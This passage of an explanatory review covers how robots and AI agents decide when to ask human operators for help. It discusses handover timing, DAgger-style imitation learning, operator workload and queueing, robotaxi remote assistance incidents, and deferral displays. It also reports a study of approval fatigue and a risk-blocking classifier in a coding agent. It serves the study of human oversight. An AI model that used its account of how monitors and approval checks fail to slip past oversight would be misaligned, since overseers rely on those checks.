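Workload fell even though alerts interrupt people. Participants said that alerts saved them from watching the robot constantly and were most useful while they were busy with the object detections. This benefit might be smaller for an operator with nothing else to do, and more alerts could cause fatigue.

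Trust did not differ significantly between the conditions, and participants rated both kinds of alert about equally useful. The fixed rule had the highest average trust score. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its alerts were easier to understand because they followed visible signs of trouble, such as the robot standing still.

The policy did seem to compare progress with and without help. It sent most of its alerts when predicted progress without help was low, and in those situations it sent more when the predicted benefit of help was high. Both predictors also worked outside the simulator, with typical errors of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

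However, the field trial included neither LinUCB nor the score rule, so it does not show whether the full method outperforms these simpler ones with real operators. Most participants were novices, and the evidence on experts comes from simulated operators who answered every alert immediately. The trial also covered only one exploration task at one site, and its logs were not detailed enough to compare how well alerts worked for different kinds of failure.

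## Passing control to the human and taking it back

In the trial with 20 operators, the exploring robot took 11 to 14 seconds on average to recover after an alert. The situation can change a lot in that time, so the result also depends on how early the agent makes the request and what it does until someone responds.

### The stages of a handover

Suppose the delivery robot is driving at 1 metre per second when its doubt score crosses the threshold, 8 metres before some plastic sheeting. The handover has five stages:

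1. *Trigger:* the robot sends a request.
2. *Waiting:* it stops, slows down or carries on.
3. *Orientation:* the operator leaves other work, opens the camera view and works out what is wrong.
4. *Action:* the operator steers, marks a path or answers a question.
5. *Return:* the robot resumes control, either when the operator gives it back or under a rule of its own.

If the operator takes 8 seconds to get oriented and 3 to act, they need 11 seconds. A robot that continues at full speed reaches the sheeting in 8 seconds, before the operator has finished. At half speed it takes 16 seconds, which gives the operator enough time. If the robot stops, it can wait as long as necessary, provided it isn't blocking a fire door.

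The *lead time* of a request is how long the operator has to respond before it is too late to help. If they need longer than that, the request takes up their attention without changing the outcome.

Designers can measure lead time by replaying failed attempts and recording how long before each failure the agent made its request. If an agent makes a request before 80 of 100 failures, but at least 11 seconds ahead in only 50 of them, its useful detection rate is 50% for an operator who needs 11 seconds' notice. Even that rate may be too high, because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens, as when a mug is sliding off a table. It is therefore better to measure lead time back from the boundary between reversible and irreversible states, which people labelled for Xie and colleagues. Lowering the level of doubt that triggers a request gives more lead time, but also more false alarms.

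### Switching rules in interactive imitation learning

Many rules for switching control come from interactive imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying a person who sometimes takes over while it practises. Recorded demonstrations alone are often not enough, because a small error can take the robot into situations that no demonstration covers. DAgger (dataset aggregation) addressed this in 2011 by having an expert supply the right action for situations the robot itself reaches. Later methods let the robot decide when to hand over control. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes three of them before introducing its own.

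SafeDAgger (2017) hands control to the human when it estimates that the robot's action would differ too much from the one the human would take. The size of the difference can be a misleading measure of risk, though. A gripper can safely take many different paths through empty space, but a small deviation matters when it closes on an object.

EnsembleDAgger (2019), which Yuan and colleagues compared with UPS, relies on disagreement among networks. It therefore misses situations that are familiar but require precision, such as bringing a spoon close to someone's mouth.

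LazyDAgger (2021) builds on SafeDAgger and uses a stricter condition for the robot to take control back than to hand it over. Suppose the estimated difference on seven successive steps is 0.52, 0.48, 0.53, 0.47, 0.51, 0.40 and 0.28. With a single threshold of 0.50, the human gets control three times, for one step each. If the robot hands control over above 0.50 but takes it back only below 0.30, the human gets control once, for six steps. Engineers call this *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

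Hoque and colleagues express the burden on the human as

B = C × (L + I)

Here C is the number of handovers, I is the number of human actions per handover, and L is the number of steps lost in switching to the human and back. If L is 5, the single threshold in the example gives a burden of 3 × (5 + 1) = 18, and the two thresholds give 1 × (5 + 6) = 11. The two thresholds are better whenever L is more than 1.5. If switching takes almost no time, they are worse because the human takes six actions instead of three.

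### Novelty, risk and a target rate

ThriftyDAgger hands control to the human when a situation is novel or risky. Novelty is the variance of the actions that several copies of the policy propose. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q is a learned function that estimates how likely the robot is to reach its goal. The training target for Q is 1 at the goal and γ times the estimate for the next step everywhere else.

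Because of the discount γ, the risk depends on the number of steps to the goal as well as the chance of failure. If γ is 0.99 and the robot is certain to succeed in 50 steps, Q is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 and the risk is 0.39. The same robot one step from the goal has a risk of 0.01.

The user chooses a target rate for requests. For a target of 1%, the system sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the robot's past scores. Either score can trigger a request, so the total can exceed the target. In the simulated task below, novelty triggered a switch on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, for a total of about 1.9%.

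The robot takes control back only when its proposed action is close to what the human is doing and its risk is below the median for situations it has met. The median is a much stricter limit than the 99th percentile, so interventions last longer.

Hoque and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. With each method, the arm started from 30 demonstrations and then practised for 10,000 steps with a human available. The table gives averages per successful practice attempt, followed by success rates after training.

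| Method | Handovers | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | none | none | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger (human decides) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
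| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, and removing either score made the policy much worse. However, the human performed more than twice as many actions per attempt as with HG-DAgger, so the robot had more examples to copy, and better timing may explain only part of the gain. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the human less than SafeDAgger if each handover loses more than about 8 steps, and less than LazyDAgger only if each handover loses more than about 52.

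In a physical test, a surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs using camera images. When trained on demonstrations alone, it failed all 15 attempts. It succeeded 10 times after training with HG-DAgger and 12 times after training with ThriftyDAgger, a difference too small to rank the two methods. With a human available during the test, the robot succeeded every time after either kind of training. None of these experiments included an agent that asked for help at random.

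### Who should start the handover

Hoque and colleagues ran a user study comparing interventions requested by robots with HG-DAgger, in which people decide when to intervene. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. In the robot-request condition, participants played a card-matching game between interventions. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots the whole time instead.

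| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Tasks completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Robot idle time (steps) | not measured | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |

With ThriftyDAgger, participants completed 80% more tasks and found 58% more pairs than with the next best method. They also reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger or constant watching. SafeDAgger did worse than constant watching, so letting the robot decide when to pass control helps only if it does so at the right times.

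These results come from one person watching three robots, and constant watching is easier with one robot. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) chose human-triggered control for a deployed robot arm because they wanted to guarantee that each task succeeded. A person who is already watching can catch mistakes that the robot doesn't ask about, and should need less time to understand the scene before taking over. The choice therefore depends on how many robots each person has to watch and how serious an unnoticed mistake would be. Designers can also combine the two, as Chernova and Veloso did.

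### A module that tries to recover before a human steps in

Many robot attempts go wrong slowly, as the robot does nothing dangerous but makes no progress. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao et al., 2026) trains a module to detect such stalls during reinforcement learning and start the recovery itself.

The module estimates a value V, which rises from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. A low value at one moment is a poor trigger, because V often dips briefly while a gripper makes contact or adjusts its hold. The module therefore uses the trend over the last K steps:

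R(t) = (1 − V(t)) · Σ gⁱ·[ε − ΔV(t−i)]

Here ΔV is the rise in value on one step, ε is the rise expected in an attempt that is going well, and g gives older steps less weight. The sum runs from i = 0 to K − 1. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the robot makes no progress for five steps. Ignoring g, the risk is 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 if V is 0.3, but only 0.01 if V is 0.9. The module therefore reacts more slowly to a stall just before completion.

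When the risk passes a threshold, the module searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar situation. Its target is a good state that the robot later reached in that attempt, and a separate policy steers the robot towards an equivalent position.

Deng and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with five tasks, including inserting a memory module into a slot and folding a towel. They added the module to HiL-SERL, a method in which a person corrects the robot as it learns. For comparison, they also added a system that predicts failures.

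| Training method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 54% | none |
| HiL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HiL-SERL with failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| HiL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The reduction in human control was large and appeared in all five tasks. The improvement in success over HiL-SERL was seven attempts in 100, which could be due to chance. The count of human steps also leaves out time spent watching, and a person still had to notice the cases the module missed.

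In two successful attempts that the paper details, the module stepped in at step 13 of 42 and at step 8 of 95. It waited until the value had stayed low for some time, which avoids needless recoveries but leaves less time to act. That delay is acceptable when a memory module is stuck against its slot, but not when a robot is approaching a staircase. Deng and colleagues warn that a poor value estimate can make the recovery start too early or too late, and that the memory may not help with new kinds of failure.

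### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Companies that run driverless vehicles on public roads employ remote staff to answer requests from the vehicles. In February and March 2026, seven of these companies described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Most requests are for clarification, meaning that the vehicle receives advice but keeps control. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human drivers.

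| Company | Who makes the request | What remote staff may do | Direct driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Vehicle | Answer questions, suggest paths | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Vehicle or rider | Change the route, move the car a short distance | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Motional | Vehicle | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another | No |
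| Zoox | Vehicle | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No |
| Aurora | Vehicle | Give information or advice | No |

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had never used its 2 mph tool outside training when it wrote its letter.

While they wait for a human to answer, Motional's vehicles usually stand still or move very slowly. Waymo's keep making their own decisions and resolve most of their questions before anyone answers. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

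According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes seconds on average. The median one-way transmission delay is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff in the Philippines. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds but 78 metres in five seconds, so the time people need to respond matters far more than the distance to their office. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, emphasizes transmission delay more and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That finding applies only to remote driving, and the report acknowledges that no study has set a limit for advice.

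Waymo does not rely on remote staff to avoid collisions. When one of its cars hit a student in Santa Monica, California, the car braked on its own. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

As of February 17, 2026, Waymo (2026) had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. There are fewer moving vehicles per agent, because some are parked or charging. At 400,000 rides a week, there are about 34 rides an hour for each agent on duty. These figures don't show how busy the agents are, because Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

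### When many cars ask at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

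More than 1,500 of the robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis also blocked each other, a problem that is hard to resolve if remote staff deal with each car separately.

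Staffing based on average demand fails in such an event because the requests have a common cause and arrive together. If 1,500 cars each send one request at the same moment, 70 human agents are free and every answer takes 20 seconds, the last car waits about seven minutes. It may then reach another dark signal and have to send a second request.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. But the rule for when cars should ask for confirmation also contributed. Waymo had introduced the requests early in its deployment, when it operated at a smaller scale. It later began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. A single update to the whole fleet can replace thousands of separate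 requests.

### A timely request with a wrong answer

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account in preliminary findings and does not yet name a probable cause.

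The request came in time and the car waited safely, so the handover failed only because the human's answer was wrong. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that this incident casts doubt on that claim. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, for example by detecting a cyclist in the way, but checking an answer about a scene it could not interpret is much harder. Since the car had already stopped, a second opinion would have delayed it only briefly, although two people looking at the same unclear image could make the same mistake.

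The incident happened a month after Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles because its cars were passing stopped school buses. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over such violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The regulator is examining whether the recall worked, according to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

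## How many requests, and how much information, a professional can handle

A company such as Waymo can work out how many remote staff it needs if it knows how often its agents send requests for help and how long each one takes to answer. If it can't hire more staff, it can work out how often its agents may send requests.

### From requests to staff

Suppose a company runs 20 delivery robots. Each robot makes 3 requests an hour, and each request takes an operator 2 minutes, so each robot needs 6 minutes of attention an hour. An operator who is busy 70% of the time spends 42 minutes an hour on requests. That is enough to serve 7 robots, so the company needs three operators.

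The idle 30% keeps the robots from waiting too long. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, describe models that treat the operator as a server working through a queue of tasks. In the simplest queue of this kind, requests arrive at random, their length varies, and the average wait is

W = S·ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here S is the average time per request and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With S = 2 minutes, a robot waits an average of 2 minutes if the operator is busy half of the time, 4.7 minutes at 70% and 18 minutes at 90%. The formula overstates the wait when there are only a few robots, because a waiting robot sends no new requests, but the wait still rises steeply when the operator is busy almost all the time.

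Sharing a queue shortens waits considerably. If three operators each handle a third of the robots' requests, they are busy 67% of the time and the average wait is 4 minutes. If all three answer from one queue, the same kind of calculation gives an average wait of less than a minute, because a robot waits only when all three are busy.

The 2 minutes should include the time an operator needs to get back to other work. Hussein and Abbass report that people can take a long time to recover from an interruption, and that frequent switching between tasks makes them slower and more prone to errors. If recovery adds a minute to each request, every robot takes up 9 minutes of the operator's time per hour, and one operator can serve only 4 robots.

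The operator's time also limits the ask rate. An operator with 42 minutes an hour can answer 21 requests at two minutes each. If seven robots each make 1,000 decisions an hour, 21 requests is an ask rate of 0.3%. At a rate of 10%, the robots would make 700 requests an hour. A simulated expert can answer that many, but a person can't unless most of the requests are consecutive and can be handled as a few long handovers.

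### Which robot gets help first

When several robots ask for help at once, their requests must be ranked. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended the methods for switching control of a single robot to fleets that learn from several people. At each time step, the system gives every robot a priority score and sends free operators to the robots with the highest scores. An operator stays with a robot for a minimum time, which keeps operators from switching back and forth between robots with similar scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if an operator is free.

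Their best-performing rule prioritizes stuck robots, then uncertain ones, then those likely to get stuck soon. Uncertainty is the disagreement among an ensemble of networks, and a separate network estimates the risk of getting stuck. The rule ignores stuck robots for an initial period because an untrained robot would soon get stuck again, and the operator's time is better spent on demonstrations that improve the policy all the robots share.

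The paper measures success as return on human effort:

ROHE = (M/N) · total reward / (1 + human time)

Return on human effort (ROHE) is (M/N) × total reward / (1 + human time), where M is the number of people, N is the number of robots, and human time is the number of steps on which a person helps a robot, in hundreds. Suppose 10 people supervise 100 robots that complete 500 tasks, each worth a reward of 1. If the robots need 4,900 steps of help, the ROHE is 0.1 × 500/(1 + 49) = 1. If they need 2,400 steps, the ROHE is 0.1 × 500/(1 + 24) = 2.

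In simulations with 100 robots and 10 programs acting as supervisors, the rule led to more completions than every alternative on all three tasks, and its return on human effort (ROHE) was also higher, by a factor of up to 8.8. One alternative set priorities at random, with the same expected amount of help, but it did not favour stuck robots, which can do nothing until someone resets them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the uncertainty score contributed.

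With four real robot arms and two people, the rule's lead was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a worse guide with real people because they choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which makes the networks' outputs differ even where no help is needed. They also assumed that people always understand a robot's situation and can switch between robots without delay.

Handling requests in a fixed order of categories can increase losses when some requests take longer than others. Suppose a robot blocking a corridor loses 10 points a minute and needs 5 minutes of help, while a robot waiting in an empty yard loses 4 points a minute and needs 1 minute. Helping the corridor robot first loses 20 points while the yard robot waits 5 minutes, but helping the yard robot first loses only 10 points while the corridor robot waits 1 minute. In scheduling theory, jobs are therefore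 ranked by the loss per minute of waiting divided by the minutes they take. This gives 10/5 = 2 for the corridor robot and 4/1 = 4 for the yard robot, so the yard robot goes first.

### What makes a request demanding

Some requests take more effort to answer than others, so counting them doesn't fully measure workload. Naming a fruit, for example, takes less effort than explaining why a robot dropped it. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) measured the workload of answering requests from a robot that helps people eat. Their online study had 106 participants: 14 with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 others.

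A simulated robot sent each participant requests while varying four things:

- the form of the request: a multiple-choice question, drawing a box around a piece of food, or an open question such as why an attempt failed
- its difficulty, easy or hard
- the interval between requests, one minute or two
- the competing task: none, adding numbers, or transcribing a video

After each request, participants answered five questions adapted from the NASA-TLX, such as how hurried the pace was. The researchers combined the ratings for mental demand, effort and time pressure into a score from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.40 for participants with real or simulated limitations and 0.36 for the rest. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group, which was nearly 0.3.

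The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the workload of the next request from its form, its difficulty, the competing task and the person's workload at the start. For participants without limitations, its average squared error was 0.057, compared with 0.094 for guessing the same value every time. Including up to five minutes of earlier requests did not improve the predictions. A typical prediction was off by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the formula is more useful for planning than for judging how one person feels at a given moment.

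The feeding robot uses the formula to set a threshold for asking for help that changes with the situation. It chooses among six ways to pick up a piece of food and estimates each one's chance of success, with a margin of error. Suppose the best option has an estimated chance of 70%, give or take 10 points, and the runner-up has 60%, give or take 15. In the worst case, the runner-up succeeds 75% of the time and the best option 60%, a gap of 15 points. The robot checks whether this gap is larger than the predicted workload times a constant that the designers choose.

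In a test with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, the robot picked up banana, carrot and melon. Its success was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and the workload from requests rose 47% less than with a robot that always asked. It asked mainly about the banana, which is soft and needs a tilted fork. The participants had no competing task, and the test did not include a robot that asked at random.

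Penalizing a robot for adding to a person's workload can also leave people with less help. In simulations with the formula fitted to participants without limitations, the robot asked about 87% of foods and had an average success per attempt of 0.67. With the formula for people with real or simulated limitations, it asked about 33% of foods, and its average success fell to 0.34. The people who most need the robot would therefore have received worse service, although some of them might prefer to answer more questions. The participant with multiple sclerosis reported a low workload with all three robots, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people with limitations often ask for help in daily life. Designers could let each user set how heavily the robot weighs workload.

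The kind of help matters as well as the form of the question. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023), people used five drones to defend a simulated airport. In the first round, they controlled all the drones to provide demonstrations. In the second, trained agents flew the drones and people corrected them when necessary. Correcting was significantly less demanding than demonstrating on every NASA-TLX scale except physical demand.

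Only 11 of the 30 people who agreed to take part provided demonstrations and completed the survey, and those who found it most tiring may have dropped out. Participants also always demonstrated first, so they had 30 to 40 rounds of practice before they began correcting. Because six scales were tested, a standard correction for multiple comparisons is relevant. The results for mental demand, effort and frustration would remain statistically significant after it, but those for time pressure and performance would not.

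### When requests become too rare

Cutting requests helps only up to a point. Hussein and Abbass review studies in which performance fell at both very high and very low workload. People with too little to do become observers and lose *situation awareness*, which has three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. An operator who gets a request about plastic sheeting has to see it on the camera, understand that painters are at work, and expect someone to step out from behind it.

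Operators also lose skill as a machine does more of the work, because they get less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, since the work left to the operator is the hardest part. Suppose training improves the delivery robots until each makes only one request in a 40-hour week. An operator with seven robots then handles seven requests a week. The company could keep the operator busy by assigning 840 robots, but nobody can know that many corridors, and most of the requests would concern situations the robots had never learned to handle.

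Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents built on language models. They argue that overseeing such agents weakens the abilities needed to oversee them, and recommend that people regularly do the task unassisted, take enforced breaks and rotate between jobs. They also suggest planting known errors among the agent's outputs. If an operator catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Without planted errors, an employer can't estimate this rate, because it never learns about the real mistakes that everyone missed.

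Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference explains why oversight is harder, but people may still be able to learn it. Much of the paper's evidence comes from users' own reports and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so an employer can't use it to estimate how quickly people who oversee agents lose their skills or how much practice would preserve them.

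### What to show the expert

The agent can send the expert the case alone, or add that it was unsure, what it would have done, how confident it is, and why. A suggestion can pull the expert towards the agent's mistake, so sending more information is not always better.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this on photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most of the photographs show no animal, and a model filters out the empty ones. If the model passed on only the 1% with the least certain classifications, people would spend about 3 hours on a month's photographs instead of 302.

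The researchers chose 80 of these doubtful photographs and asked 198 people recruited online whether each contained an animal. Every participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The model was right on exactly half of the 80 photographs. The last two figures in the table follow from averages given in the paper.

| Message shown with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
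| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred helped them, but showing them its prediction did more harm than good. Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model's correct answers, so seeing them could not help much, but the model's wrong answers came on photographs that people also found hard.

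The balance depends on how often the model is right about the cases it defers. If the two effects stay the same, showing the prediction pays off only when

5.1·a > 8.7·(1 − a), or a > 63%

where a is the model's accuracy on deferred cases. On all the photographs that this model would have deferred, its accuracy was 57.7%, so the prediction would still have done slight harm. A good deferral rule sends people the cases the model is likely to get wrong, which are also the cases where its suggestion is least useful.

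Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people looked. The effect could fade in practice, because an operator who receives only deferred cases would see the message every time, whereas participants saw it on only half of the photographs. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to other data or to experts, although the message also helped two specialists who took the same test. They cite a similar danger in medicine, where an earlier study found that incorrect advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate.

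Showing people the agent's confidence is not a simple remedy, because they interpret probabilities unreliably and the numbers may be badly calibrated. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users rarely study explanations in detail, and that a fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. They recommend that people record their own decision before they see the agent's. For the delivery robot, the operator's screen could first show the camera image and the time left to answer, and reveal the robot's plan only after the operator has chosen. If the two disagreed, the operator would have a reason to look again. This takes longer, so it suits rare, serious decisions better than frequent small ones.

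*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* gives advice for agents already in use, based on a review of the field rather than an experiment. Explanations should be short, appear when the user wants them and be easy to switch off. An explanation that comes several seconds late is useless to someone supervising a car. The paper proposes a warning light, like those on a dashboard, that comes on when the agent's uncertainty passes a threshold. It also proposes a check at startup that would let the user confirm that the agent has understood its surroundings.

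A warning light demands less of users than a request does, because they can finish what they are doing before looking at it. It still needs a well-chosen threshold. When mistakes are rare, most warnings are false alarms, and users soon ignore a light that usually comes on for no reason.

### Approving the same kind of prompt all day

When a coding agent's requests are frequent and almost always harmless, users approve nearly all of them. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts.

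That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since perhaps 99% of the commands deserve approval. To test for carelessness, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The researchers then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky.

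| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Together, if both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, although long sessions may have differed from short ones in other ways.

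The comparison favours auto mode in some respects, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no files of their own to lose. More importantly, the trial's published results don't include a false alarm rate, the share of safe commands that auto mode blocks. The 89% means little without it, because a program that blocked every command would have stopped all 1,053. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, saw at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

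Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

The most useful finding for designers may be that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. More rejections are natural because a plan is a matter of preference, but plans also arrive less often and contain enough context to judge. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work before the person reviews all the changes together. That works only for changes someone can still undo, so deleting a database would need its own approval.

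Too many prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approve commands automatically. Some of these rules covered any command. In auto mode, the classifier makes most of the decisions, and the agent returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The company still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

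Employers could watch for signs of approval fatigue, such as people spending less time on each review while approving just as often. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may respond by leaving each prompt open longer without reading it.

### A machine score that allocates radiologists

The strongest evidence that a machine score can direct professional attention well comes from breast cancer screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden used a fixed program, not a reinforcement learning agent. The program scores mammograms, takes no further actions and does not learn from the radiologists' answers. But the trial measured how using these scores to direct attention affected real radiologists and the people they screened, which most studies of when an agent should ask a human leave out.

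In standard European screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, women were randomly assigned to this arrangement or to one in which the program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues published the first results in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023:

| | Standard reading | Reading by score |
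|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 40,024 | 39,996 |
| Readings by radiologists | 83,231 | 46,345 |
| Cancers found | 203 | 244 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening had missed. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with reading by score and 1.76 with standard reading. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its aim of showing that reading by score was not worse.

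MASAI differs from deferral because a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the score decided only which ones got a second reading. The radiologists also saw the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. The trial therefore tested the allocation of readings and the display of the program's findings together, and cannot show how much each contributed. It also had no group in which mammograms were chosen at random for a second reading.

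## What the agent learns from human answers

In the MASAI trial, the program kept scoring mammograms the same way whatever the radiologists decided. By contrast, an agent that learns from its expert can use one answer, right or wrong, in hundreds of later decisions, so it should need fewer requests over time but can also repeat the expert's mistakes.

### Three ways to use an answer

Suppose the delivery robot stops in front of plastic sheeting and the operator tells it to turn left. The simplest use of this answer is *imitation*. Training treats "left" as the correct output for that camera image and reduces the loss

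−ln p(left)

If the policy gave turning left a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and it falls to 0.11 once the probability reaches 0.9. The DAgger family of methods learns this way. The agent learns quickly, but it copies the operator's mistakes and cannot learn to do better than the operator.

The agent can also store the human's answer in its *replay buffer*, a store of past experience from which many agents with a Q-function learn. Each entry holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. When the operator tells the robot to turn left, the robot does so, stores what happened and later updates its Q-values from that entry, just as it does after its own choices. If turning left led to a dead end, the low reward lowers the Q-value of turning left there, so the agent can learn that the operator was wrong. However, a few answers may have little effect on learning when the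 buffer holds many thousands of other entries.

Designers can make the answers count for more by drawing them from the buffer more often or by adding a second loss for them. One such loss is

L = max [Q(s, a) + M·(1 if a is not the expert's action, otherwise 0)] − Q(s, expert's action)

where the maximum is over all actions a. Suppose M is 0.8, and the robot values turning left at 5.0 and turning right at 5.5. The loss is 5.5 + 0.8 − 5.0 = 1.3. It reaches zero when the value of turning left is at least 0.8 above every other value. The ordinary Q-learning updates continue alongside it, so experience can still outweigh the expert's advice.

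The third use is as a label for a *reward model*, a network that learns what people want. Here the human judges behaviour instead of supplying it, for example by choosing the better of two short video clips. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the clips, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is

P(first) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

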